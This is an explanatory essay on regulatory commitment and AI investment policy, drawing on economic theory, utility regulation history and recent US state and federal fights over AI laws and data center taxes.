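# Regulatory stability for AI investors and commitments to lax AI rules

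## What it means for a government to bind itself

Governments often want private firms to invest heavily in projects that take many years to pay off, such as power stations or, more recently, the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. Firms then have to guess what the rules will be a decade later. A government can make this easier to predict by making the rules hard for itself or its successors to change. Economists call this a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for the one who made it.

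In AI policy the idea comes up mostly in the United States, where politicians have argued since 2025 over whether federal law should stop the states from writing their own AI rules. The argument for such a bar sounds like an argument for stability. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, granted that it would in principle give developers consistent rules nationwide. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank critical of the idea, replied in effect that the largest technology firms want a more permissive legal environment as well as a clearer one. A single law can be both consistent and permissive. In late 2025 President Trump prepared an executive order to secure a "minimally burdensome, uniform national policy framework for AI," as quoted in MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*. That phrase covers how strict the rules are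 and whether they differ from state to state, but not whether they will last. An investor hoping for stability could easily read that into it.

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, meaning a fixed-term ban on making or enforcing certain rules. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the proposal exempted state laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it. Because of this exemption, a state could have loosened its rules during the ban but not tightened them. The proposal was therefore a commitment against tightening, which makes it hard for a government to adopt stricter rules later, rather than a commitment against loosening, which makes it hard to weaken them. A policy meant only to keep the rules stable would have to make both changes hard.

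### Why a plain promise is not enough

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account of why governments need such devices. Their simplest example, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will not pay for levees. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government pays for the levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when a government announces it stops being best once others have acted on it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, which retells the story with bailouts in place of levees, adds that the public has seen what policymakers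 did after earlier floods and may dismiss the next "no bailout" announcement as empty.

Kydland and Prescott's result comes from the order of events. People act first, based on what they expect, and the government chooses afterward, when it can no longer influence what they did. This can happen without anyone being foolish or corrupt. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences when the two won the economics Nobel, stresses that the result does not require a conflict between the government's aims and its citizens', or an unforeseen shock.

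A two-period version makes this exact. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what private people do in the first and second periods, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period considers only what π₂ will do from then on, because x₁ has already happened. A government that fixes π₂ in advance has one more term to consider:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

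The first factor measures how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect. The bracket measures how much those decisions affect welfare, both directly and through their effect on later decisions. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting, and a commitment has no value of this kind. So anyone asking for a promise of stable rules should be able to show that investment would change without the promise and that the change would matter to the public.

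The simple version of the model also leaves out anything the government might learn between the announcement and the decision, which seems important for AI. Kydland and Prescott note that one can add uncertainty by letting the plan depend on what people later observe, but such a plan is different from a promise that the rules will stay as they are.

Most people already accept the argument in the case of patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few would propose this because it would leave the next inventor with little reason to invent. The law sets the length of a patent in advance, balancing the incentive to invent against the cost to buyers.

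Promises of this kind matter most to someone with a sunk investment, meaning money spent on an asset that would lose most of its value if moved, sold or put to another use. Power plants are the standard example. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, point out that an investor is exposed whenever its commitment is firmer than the regulator's, and a finished plant is far harder to reverse than a regulator's promise. The regulator can worsen the terms once the plant is built, and investors who expect this may never build, a problem economists call hold-up.

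### How strict a rule is, and how hard it is to change

A government can commit to strict rules as well as lax ones. *Environmental Policy Flexibility, Search and Innovation* (Haščič, Johnstone and Kalamova, 2009) lists "stringency," or how ambitious the target is, separately from "certainty," or whether the signal to investors is consistent, foreseeable and credible. The paper predicts that strict policies will encourage innovation in pollution control and uncertain ones will discourage it, so it favors policies that are both strict and certain. This may not fully carry over to AI, because pollution rules create the market for pollution-control equipment. A company that sells safety audits of AI models would be in a similar position, but a developer that has to pay for the audits might well prefer lax rules. The developer could still choose a strict rule it can plan around over a lax one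 that may be gone next year.

Regulatory stability means that rules, whether strict or lax, change only in foreseeable ways. AI policy already has examples of stable and unstable rules of both kinds.

The 2025 moratorium would have been lax and hard to change, at least for the states, because no state could have lifted it alone. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes it as a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI models and systems, which the Senate struck from a larger bill on July 1, 2025.

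Federal policy since then has been lax and easy to change. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) found that no significant federal AI legislation or regulation had accompanied the administration's policy pronouncements, while 38 states adopted AI laws in 2025 alone. A later president can revoke an executive order by signing another.

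Colorado's AI Act was both strict and easy to change. Jung (2026) describes what happened in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block enforcement. Two weeks later, the US Department of Justice joined the case against the law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement fully. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a bill to repeal the Act and replace it with a narrower one.

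The European Union's AI Act is strict and comparatively hard to change, since the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to any amendment. But they agreed to one in mid-2026, less than two years after the Act's publication. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which the service has since updated, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards those rules rely on. The amendment also tightened the Act by adding new prohibitions.

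How hard a policy is to change is a matter of degree, and a policy can be hard to change even if the government has promised nothing. Political scientists use the term "veto players" for those whose agreement a government needs before it can alter the status quo. Policy tends to be more stable when there are more veto players, as Gilardi (2005) explains in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, so a country with many may have less need of special devices to bind itself.

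### The devices, and whom they bind

In the United States, the federal government and the fifty states each make law in their own right, an arrangement that the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Law of Preemption* (2020) calls "dual sovereignty". When federal and state law conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority. Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption".

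A government that wants its rules to last, or wants to control how long they last, has six main devices:

- A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it, so anyone who wants a change has to win a new vote.
- Preemption takes a subject away from the states, which cannot take it back by themselves.
- An independent agency gives decisions to officials whom elected politicians cannot easily dismiss or overrule.
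- A contract gives a particular firm or lender a claim it can take to court if the government breaks its word.
- A treaty turns a domestic policy into a promise to other countries, which can object or retaliate if the government abandons it.
- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

The sunset clause belongs with the other ways a government can bind itself because it sets how long they hold, even though it makes a law easier to get rid of. A House draft of June 2026, for instance, would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. That is much shorter than the ten years of the earlier moratorium.

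A legislature has the most trouble binding its own successors. The English jurist William Blackstone held that Parliament could not do it at all, and Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, traces the reasoning to Cicero, who held that whoever repeals a law also repeals the clause that forbids its repeal. American courts apply the same principle. An Ohio statute once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as its county's seat, and the Supreme Court found that this could not stop a later legislature from moving it. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, think the principle is a mistake. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds rule itself. This escapes Cicero's objection, and they see no good reason to forbid it, since a government that could bind itself this way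 might, for example, borrow more cheaply. But this is still only a proposal, so if Congress banned state AI laws for ten years, the next Congress could lift the ban with an ordinary act.

A legislature that cannot bind its successors can still make repeal awkward. When members of Congress wanted to close military bases but expected to give in to local pressure, they handed the choice to a body outside Congress, an arrangement Posner and Vermeule call a weak form of entrenchment. Contracts can constrain a government more strongly. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had breached its contracts with several financial institutions, even though the Court treated the rule against binding successors as a constitutional axiom.

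Congress can bind the states much more firmly than it can bind itself. Courts enforce preemption whether it is explicit or implied, and Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, note that Congress can also insert a savings clause to protect chosen kinds of state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which bars laxer ones. Whether anyone else can preempt state law is disputed. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That goes too far for agencies in general, since Adkins and colleagues list federal regulations alongside statutes as a source of preemption. But an agency needs authority from Congress before it can regulate, and a president's order is not a statute.

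Independent agencies have recently become a weaker way for the US government to bind itself. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on June 29, 2026 (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. It overturned a 1935 precedent, but a companion ruling left the Federal Reserve's protection in place (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). Congress could still create an AI regulator, but it probably could not protect the regulator's head from dismissal.

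When a government binds itself, investors with sunk money gain. The public may gain too, if the promise brings in investment at a lower price, and so can the politicians in office. Gilardi, who studied 119 regulators in 17 West European countries, found that governments set up independent agencies partly to reassure investors, partly to protect their policies from the next coalition, and partly because they copied one another. A party that expects to be back in power soon has less reason to set up such an agency, because it would limit its own choices as well as its opponents'.

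The flood-plain argument fits federal preemption of state AI laws poorly, for much the same reason. Kydland and Prescott explain why a government may gain by restricting itself, but under preemption one government would restrict fifty others, most of which have promised investors nothing. A defender of preemption could answer that states are the ones tempted to change the rules after the money is spent, so only Congress can make the promise believable. That answer works if AI investors are exposed in the same way as power plant owners.

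People who argue about how to bind governments on AI take four main positions, and some hold more than one. Some want governments to promise investors not to change the rules in ways that destroy the value of existing investments. Others want to bar tighter rules on AI development, especially from the states. Others want to bar looser rules, so that a later government cannot drop safety requirements when they become inconvenient. And some want to keep the rules changeable, because nobody yet knows what AI will be able to do or what rules it will need.

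## The case for protecting investors: lessons from utility regulation

People who want governments to promise investors stable terms can draw on long experience with utilities, the companies that supply electricity, gas, water and telephone service. Governments are unusually tempted to squeeze these companies. In *The Institutions of Regulation*, Spiller and Tommasi (2004) attribute this to a combination of three features. Much of a utility's investment is sunk, in things like cables and trenches. Economies of scale leave room for only a few suppliers in each place, so customers suspect them of overcharging. And nearly every voter buys the product and notices its price. A steel mill also requires a large sunk investment, but few voters pay attention to the price of steel.

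A government can take the value of a utility's sunk investment without taking over the company. Once a plant is built, its owner will keep running it at any price that covers the running costs, because closing it would lose even more. The government can therefore hold the price near that level without interrupting service, at least until the plant wears out. The water company Azurix complained of similar treatment in Argentina. It paid almost $440 million in 1999 for a large water concession in the province of Buenos Aires. Two years later it decided to give up the concession and go to international arbitration, saying the province had broken its promises about revenue.

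### The game, move by move

Blackmon and Zeckhauser analyze the problem as a game. In its simplest version there are four moves:

1. Consumers choose a regulator, who will stay in office for the life of the plant.
2. The firm decides whether to build.
3. The regulator sets the price.
4. Consumers buy as much as they want at that price.

In their example, the plant costs 700 to build and each unit of service costs 10 to supply. At a price of p, consumers buy 100 − p units. Everyone knows what the regulator wants, so before the firm spends anything, it can work out what she will do later.

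If the plant is already built and the regulator cares only about consumers, she will set the price at 10, the lowest price at which the firm will keep operating. Consumers buy 90 units and gain 4,050, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The firm loses its entire investment of 700. A firm that expects this will not build the plant, so neither it nor consumers will gain anything.

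A regulator who weighs the firm and the consumers equally has the same problem. At a price of 10, the two sides together gain 3,350 (the consumers' 4,050 minus the firm's 700). At about 18.6, the price that covers the full cost, they would gain 3,313, slightly less because some people buy less at the higher price. Once the plant is built, this regulator will also cut the price to 10 to gain the extra 37. The firm expects that, so it does not build, and the 3,313 is lost.

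If the regulator can commit to a price before the firm decides whether to build, the best price she can promise for consumers is 18.6, the lowest that covers the firm's full cost. Consumers then gain 3,313. No firm would build on the terms that would give them 4,050, so the alternative is zero. Even a regulator loyal only to consumers therefore gains by promising to repay capital.

If the regulator cannot bind herself, consumers are better off with one who favors the firm. A regulator who cared only about profit would set the price at 55, leaving consumers with about 1,013 and the firm with 1,325. That is a poor deal for consumers, but better than having no plant. They would do better still with a regulator who favored the firm just enough for it to recover its investment.

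### What a doubtful promise costs

Most real promises fall somewhere between binding and worthless. A simpler example shows how much the doubt matters. A plant costs 100 to build and 30 to run, and is worth 150 to consumers, so building it produces a gain of 20. Let q be the probability that the regulator breaks her promise and pays only the running cost. The firm then receives the promised price P with probability 1 − q, and 30 otherwise. It breaks even when

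(1 − q)P + 30q = 130, which gives P = 30 + 100/(1 − q).

With a perfectly reliable regulator, the price is 130. At q = 0.1, the firm needs a price of 141. At q = 0.2, it needs 155, which is more than the plant is worth to consumers, so the firm does not build. Whenever q is above 1/6, the plant goes unbuilt and the gain of 20 is lost.

Below the cutoff, the doubt costs consumers nothing on average. They pay 141 when the regulator keeps her word and 30 when she does not, which still averages 130. In practice, doubt would probably start to harm consumers below the cutoff, because they buy less at a higher price and some investors want a higher return for bearing risk. But the example suggests that a very profitable project can go ahead despite a lot of doubt. If the plant were worth 230 to consumers instead of 150, the firm would still build with q at nearly one half.

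### Nuclear plants

Blackmon and Zeckhauser take their main evidence from American nuclear power. In the 1970s and 1980s, state regulators often ruled that a utility's managers had made imprudent decisions, and refused to let the company charge customers for part of its spending. In 1987, the US Energy Department's statistics office put the total disallowed spending on nuclear plants at $2–3 billion, and expected it to reach about $5–6 billion once regulators had reviewed the plants then under construction. Six billion dollars would be about 6% of what utilities invested in nuclear plants from 1974 to 1987.

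In the example above, a firm that expected to lose 6% of its capital would still build, but it would need a price of 136 instead of 130. Losses at particular plants can be much larger than an industry average, though, and regulators could also take money less visibly by lowering the return they allowed on everything a company owned. Blackmon and Zeckhauser calculate that new utility investments earned an average real return of less than 2% a year over the same period. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) mention in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* that American electric utilities traded at 70% of their book value in the 1970s, so investors thought the companies were worth less than their accounts showed.

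It is hard to say how much of this came from broken promises. New power plants had become expensive, and many utilities had overestimated demand and built too much. Some projects may have been bad decisions, in which case regulators were right to make shareholders pay for them.

The timing of the losses is more suggestive. From 1976 to 1980, household electricity prices rose by 11.5% a year and the real return on new utility plant was −3.4%. From 1982 to 1987, prices rose by only 3.9% a year and the return was 6.0%. Blackmon and Zeckhauser think regulators were responding to public anger. Customers protest against a large price increase even if costs justify it, but they hardly notice when a price should have fallen and did not. A regulator can therefore limit price increases when costs rise and repay investors, though inefficiently, by keeping prices up when costs fall. This seems to have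 happened with natural gas between 1984 and 1987, when the wholesale price fell by $1.08 per thousand cubic feet and the household price by only $0.58, which let the gas companies keep about $4.9 billion over three years.

### The next plant as a hostage

Investors built power plants even though regulators were strongly tempted to cheat them. Blackmon and Zeckhauser think the most important reason was that consumers kept needing new plants. Cheating investors would have made it harder to raise money for the next plant, so consumers' future demand gave regulators a reason not to cheat.

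This works only while another project is always on the way. If investors can foresee a last plant, or just a long gap before the next one, it becomes a one-shot game again. Many electric utilities were in that position in the 1970s and 1980s, when they had more capacity than they needed. Evans, Levine and Trillas (2006), in *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation*, draw a similar lesson from earlier theoretical work. When equipment lasts a long time and demand grows slowly, the damage from a regulator's cheating may not appear for years, which is too late to deter a short-sighted regulator.

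A regulator also has more to gain by refusing to pay for a $1 billion nuclear plant than for a $50 million gas turbine, and a utility that builds small plants has to go back to its investors sooner. Blackmon and Zeckhauser therefore expected smaller plants to make regulators more reliable, although utilities were choosing them for other reasons. They hoped for the same effect from competitive bidding, in which the regulator approves the price before anyone spends money on construction.

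### How five countries restrained themselves

If the prospect of future projects does not restrain a government, it needs some other restraint. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It finds that many different regulatory procedures can work well, as long as something prevents officials from acting arbitrarily. Without such a restraint, private companies will not make long-term investments, and state ownership may be the only workable option.

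In later work, which Cherry summarizes in *An Institutional Perspective on Assessing Real Options Values in Telecommunications Cost Models*, they named three restraints that have to operate together: limits on what the regulator can decide, limits on changing the regulatory system itself, and institutions that enforce both. A precise price formula gives investors little protection if the government can replace it next year.

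Chile put its promise in a statute, which Galal and Nauriyal (1995) describe in *Regulation of Telecom in Developing Countries*. Regulators based prices on what an efficient company's costs would be and reviewed them every five years. Disputes over prices went to three arbitrators, one picked by each side and the third by agreement. Presidents rarely had a majority in the legislature, so a government could not easily rewrite the law.

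The same approach would have been weak in Jamaica, where the governing party usually controls parliament and can repeal what its predecessor passed. Jamaica also had a bad record with investors. *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (Spiller 1992) recounts that after independence in 1962 the government told the telephone company to expect no more price increases, and its parent company stopped investing. In 1988 the government tried a contract instead, giving the company 25-year licences with a return on equity of 17.5–20% after tax. The company could take a dispute to Jamaica's Supreme Court and from there to the Privy Council in London, which no Jamaican government controlled.

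Argentina and the Philippines did less to restrain themselves. Argentina regulated its newly private telephone companies by presidential decree, and Spiller reports that the government unilaterally changed their licences a few months after the sale. In the Philippines, a court ruling capped the return at 12%, but nothing adjusted prices for inflation. From 1972 to 1986, the president could also remove any judge. The main telephone company protected itself through political connections.

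Galal and Nauriyal compared investment before and after reform in these four countries and three others:

| Country | Main restraint on the government | Yearly growth in phone lines, before and after | Average yearly investment, before and after (millions of 1987 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Detailed statute and divided legislature | 7.5%, 14.3% | 48, 238 |
| Jamaica | Licence with appeal to London | 6.2%, 18.8% | 27, 97 |
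| Mexico | Concern for its reputation with investors | 7.0%, 12.8% | 541, 1,752 |
| Venezuela | Concern for its economic reforms | 6.5%, 11.8% | 157, 247 |
| Argentina | Concern for its economic reforms | 5.3%, 9.4% | 525, 649 |
| Philippines | Very little | 7.2%, 4.9% | 274, 192 |
| Malaysia | Very little (the state still owned 75%) | 17.6%, 12.3% | 500, 317 |

Investment grew by the largest multiples in Chile and Jamaica, which had the firmest restraints, but it also more than tripled in Mexico, which had no comparable legal protection. Most of these countries privatized their telephone companies in the same year as the reform, so the figures mix the effect of a credible promise with the effect of private ownership. Argentina's "after" period covers only two years. The comparison fits the theory, but seven countries are too few to show how much the restraints contributed.

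Jamaica's promise also had drawbacks. The number of phone lines per employee fell from 35 to 26, while it rose in every other country in the group. A company with a guaranteed return has little reason to economize. Spiller warned in 1992 that such a high return and long monopoly might tempt a later government to renegotiate. *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) describes how this happened. In 1998 the government licensed satellite operators, some of which bypassed the company's international service. When the company sued, the attorney general argued that the government had acted unconstitutionally in granting the 1988 licences. A more modest promise might have lasted longer, because a later government would have had less to gain from breaking it.

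*Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, Levy and Spiller's World Bank comparison of five countries, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to changing circumstances. Levy and Spiller concede that some countries may need inflexible rules to attract any investment. Other countries can give their regulators a good deal of discretion and still attract investment, because other institutions keep the regulators in check. So rigid rules seem to be mostly a substitute for trustworthy institutions, and a country with strong courts probably needs them less.

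### Britain's unlikely success

Investment in British telecommunications jumped after the government privatized British Telecom in the 1980s, even though Britain seemed poorly placed to make promises that investors could trust. One party usually controls both Parliament and the government, so it can undo a court decision with a new law. British courts also seldom overturned regulators' decisions.

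Spiller and Vogelsang's explanation begins with the British courts, which had a strong tradition of upholding contracts. The government wrote the pricing rules into British Telecom's licence, which the courts would enforce much like a contract. Changing the licence against the company's will involved several agencies, including the competition authority. Informal habits also helped. Ministers normally followed the regulator's recommendations and announced major changes in advance, and senior civil servants kept their jobs when governments changed. A minister could have broken with these habits to cut telephone bills, but they mattered to the rest of government too, so breaking them would have done harm beyond telephone regulation.

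The licence limited average price increases to inflation minus a set percentage, and regulators gradually tightened this price cap. Spiller and Vogelsang think the regulators were mostly responding to growing competition and falling costs. Investors accepted the stricter terms because the changes came through a procedure they could follow.

Spiller and Vogelsang admit that investors may have been confident partly because the Conservatives kept winning elections. During that time, nobody knew whether the arrangement would survive a change of party. But Evans and colleagues reported in 2006 that the later Labour government had kept the independent regulators with only minor changes.

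### Regulators who lean toward the industry

Evans and colleagues also return to the idea that consumers may gain from a regulator who favors the firm. In their model, a firm can spend money now to lower its fixed costs later. A government that answers only to well-informed voters would pass all of the savings on to them, so the firm does not invest. Suppose the government instead hands the decision to an independent regulator, who sets the price to maximize

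W + αΠ,

where W is the consumers' net benefit, Π is the firm's profit and α is the weight she gives to profit. If the firm at least breaks even at the price she prefers, that price is

p = cαη / (α(η − 1) + 1),

where c is the cost of supplying one more unit and η is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Take η = 2. A regulator who weighs both sides equally (α = 1) would like to set the price at c, which leaves nothing to cover fixed costs. One who gives profit double weight sets it at 1.33c. As α grows, the price approaches 2c, which is what an unregulated monopolist would charge. The government wants someone in between, with α high enough that the firm invests but low enough that consumers still come out ahead.

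This still leaves a commitment problem, because the government now has to promise not to overrule the regulator. Levine and Rickman (2003), in *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, think this promise is easier to keep than a promise about prices. Candidates for regulator have track records, so investors can see what kind of regulator they are getting, and in Britain regulators' contracts gave them considerable protection from political interference.

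Evans and colleagues show that, in their model, lobbying can produce the same investment as an independent regulator. If enough voters know little about utility policy, both political parties will accept campaign donations from the firm and promise it a higher price, and the firm will invest. They cite Spain as a close real case, with firms and government negotiating behind closed doors, fairly high investment and considerable inefficiency. High investment is therefore weak evidence that a country has a good regulator, because a captured one could produce it too.

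Statistical studies give some support to the case for independent regulators. In a study described by Evans and colleagues, Wallsten compared countries and found that telephone networks grew more where privatization came with a separate regulator. But his data recorded only whether a separate regulator existed, not whether it was independent. Gual and Trillas built a more detailed index of independence and found no robust effect, though their index covered only one year. Besley and Coate compared American states and found lower electricity prices where voters elect the regulators but more investment where politicians appoint them.

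Blackmon and Zeckhauser cite two older American studies that show how large the differences might be. Brewer and Mann found that in the 1970s, when costs were rising fast, shareholders in electric companies under appointed regulators earned 3.9% a year more than shareholders in companies under elected ones. In the early 1980s, shareholders in companies under elected regulators earned 2.6% a year more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Norton studied 92 electric utilities from 1951 to 1975 and found that strong regulation went with less risk for investors in that period. When the whole stock market moved by 1%, share prices moved by an average of 0.70% for unregulated companies and 0.58% for strongly regulated ones, a statistically significant difference.

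### What the investors were promised

American utility investors never had a guarantee that the rules would stay the same. State laws typically promised an "opportunity to earn" a "fair and reasonable" return on "prudent" investment. Cherry explains that the Constitution supports this promise by forbidding the government to take private property for public use without compensation. A utility must have a reasonable chance to recover its costs and earn about what other businesses with similar risks earn. But since the Supreme Court decided *FPC v. Hope Natural Gas* in 1944, courts have judged the overall result for the company rather than the regulator's method, so a regulator can change the method. Spiller says that protecting investors from expropriation does not require guaranteeing the company a profit in all circumstances, and Spiller and Tommasi add that guaranteed returns may be necessary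 only where governments are especially tempted to cheat.

The word "prudent" limits the promise further. Under the prudence test, regulators usually ask whether a company's decision was wise given the information available at the time. A company that built a sensible plant and was unlucky should get its money back, but its shareholders bear the loss if it planned carelessly.

The test is weak because regulators apply it after the company has spent the money, when they have a reason to find fault. Some states responded by reviewing a utility's plans in advance, which makes it awkward for a regulator to call the same plans foolish later. But with advance approval, the regulator has to rely largely on information from the company, and the company may stop trying to keep costs down. Blackmon and Zeckhauser conclude that the best arrangement may involve "less than perfect commitment." A promise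 can also allow prices to vary with costs or demand.

Promises of this kind concern money and leave the government free to tighten safety or environmental rules. Suppose the plant cost 100 to build and 30 to run, and after it opens the government requires safety equipment that adds 10 to the running cost. A regulator who keeps her promise raises the price from 130 to 140, so the investors still recover what they spent, and consumers still gain 10 from having the plant. If she refuses to raise the price, the investors lose 10. The promise therefore determines who pays for the new rule. Anyone who cites utilities as a precedent for banning new AI safety rules is asking for more protection than utility investors got.

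The two are not always easy to tell apart. Spiller and Tommasi point out that a government can use quality requirements, just as it can use prices, to take the value of a company's sunk investments. Cherry notes that a company may have a claim if a policy change prevents it from recovering past investments, and that a court can either order compensation or strike down the policy. A government that wants to tighten its rules without breaking its commitments to investors may therefore have to compensate them for some of their losses.

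This argument assumes that the investment is sunk. Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue that when a firm is not risking capital in this way, consumers gain nothing from a commitment, and the firm can use it to exploit them.

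## Whether AI investors face the same risk as utility investors

AI companies spend money on buildings, power connections, chips and trained models, and only some of that money is as hard to recover as money spent on a power station. Blackman and Zeckhauser measure how much a government could take as an asset's cost minus what the owner could recover by scrapping it. Economists call this difference an "appropriable quasi-rent." It is most of the cost of a power station, because the station suits only one place and one purpose, but it is small for a delivery van, which the owner can drive to another state and sell.

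### Buildings, power connections, chips and models

Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, cost $50–60 billion. About $35 billion of that went to Nvidia. The rest paid for the building, cooling, electrical equipment and anything bought from other suppliers.

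The building is the part of a data center most like a power station. Amazon spreads the cost of a building over as much as 40 years in its accounts, and a hall designed for heavy electrical loads would be worth far less as a warehouse than it cost to build. The owner could sell it to another data center company, but the buyer would have to deal with the same state government and would offer less if that government had treated the first owner badly.

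Power connections also last for decades and stay where they are. A new one can take years to get, so an existing connection may be the most valuable thing about a site. But the electric utility often builds and owns the lines and substations, in which case much of the sunk money is the utility's.

Owners can truck chips to another state, and chips lose their value quickly. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, because AI technology was changing faster. Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two or three years would be more realistic. Delay is a serious risk for assets with such short lives. An owner who has to leave five-year chips idle for a year loses about a fifth of their working life, while a building that stands empty for a year loses perhaps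 a fortieth. A state has little power over chips that can leave, but the federal government has more, because its export controls restrict where the most advanced ones can go.

The cost of training a model is entirely sunk. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, at about $170 million, and the best current models have presumably cost much more. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison. In this respect a model resembles a utility, because if a government capped the price just above the running cost, the developer would keep selling but never recover the cost of training.

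But the developer can run the model from anywhere and sell it in many countries, so no single state controls more than a fraction of its revenue. Models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had removed it from ChatGPT by May 2025. And because several companies sell competing models, customers have little reason to ask for price controls. That could change if most voters came to depend on one or two suppliers.

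### How states have changed the terms

Data centers' customers are spread around the world, so a state with many data centers has no household price to cut, but it can raise the centers' taxes. Around 38 to 40 states exempt data center equipment or electricity from sales tax, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year this way, according to Cobler and Mahajan's *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (2026).

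Washington State may offer the closest parallel to a utility hold-up. Lawmakers there exempted servers in rural counties from tax in 2010 and extended the exemption to the Seattle area in 2022. They have since ended it for replacement servers but kept it for other server equipment, a change the governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year. Companies with data centers in Washington must replace their servers every few years, so the change fell on owners who had already invested. Governor Bob Ferguson now proposes to end the last exemption for new data centers too, but companies that have not yet built can build elsewhere.

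The size of such a charge can be estimated from Huang's figures. Texas has a 6.25% state sales tax, which comes to about $2.2 billion on $35 billion of chips. Without an exemption, the owner would owe roughly that much each time it replaced the chips. It could put the next set in another state, but it would probably stay and pay the tax, because moving would mean leaving behind a building and electrical equipment that had cost $15–25 billion. So even though the chips can be moved, the state can use them to charge the building's owner repeatedly.

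Other states have made smaller or mixed changes. In 2025 Minnesota ended its exemption for data centers' electricity but extended its exemption for their equipment from 20 years to 35. Arizona's 2026 budget froze the state's exemption through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Virginia adopted the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use but kept its main exemption (Taylor, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, 2026). North Carolina lawmakers agreed on a budget that would trim the tax breaks without ending them (Skibell, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*, 2026).

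Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, put the possible increase in the cost of a data center from losing an exemption at 7% or more, about the same proportion that American regulators disallowed on nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison slightly overstates the data center owners' complaint, because the nuclear owners lost money they had spent on the plant, whereas a data center that loses an exemption starts paying a tax that many other businesses already pay. The owner has a much stronger complaint if the state promised the exemption for a fixed number of years.

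Utility investors also had a protection that data center owners may be losing. Regulators kept their commitments to utility investors largely because consumers would soon need another plant. Many voters do not want another data center, so they have little reason to treat the owners of existing ones well. On Election Day in 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one, as Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. A year earlier, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, had banned new data centers for twelve months. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on stopping new approvals until the state had protections for electricity and water. Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27% of the country's planned data center capacity.

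However, these bans mostly affect companies that have not built yet. Such a company may lose what it spent on land and permits, but it keeps most of its capital. The owner of a finished data center might even gain, because a ban on new ones limits supply.

### When the utility is the one at risk

Electric utilities have their own hold-up problem with data centers, because they can't threaten to leave as a data center company can. To serve a large data center, a utility may have to build substations, lines and sometimes power plants that will last for decades. If the data center then closes, or uses half the power it asked for, the utility's other customers may have to cover the cost.

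Regulators have responded by requiring data centers to make long-term payment commitments. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved terms for new data centers that want more than 25 megawatts from the utility AEP Ohio. They must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. They must also show that they can afford these payments, and pay a fee if they cancel. Virginia's regulators approved similar terms for Dominion Energy that November, with 14-year contracts and minimum charges of 85% for power delivery and 60% for generation.

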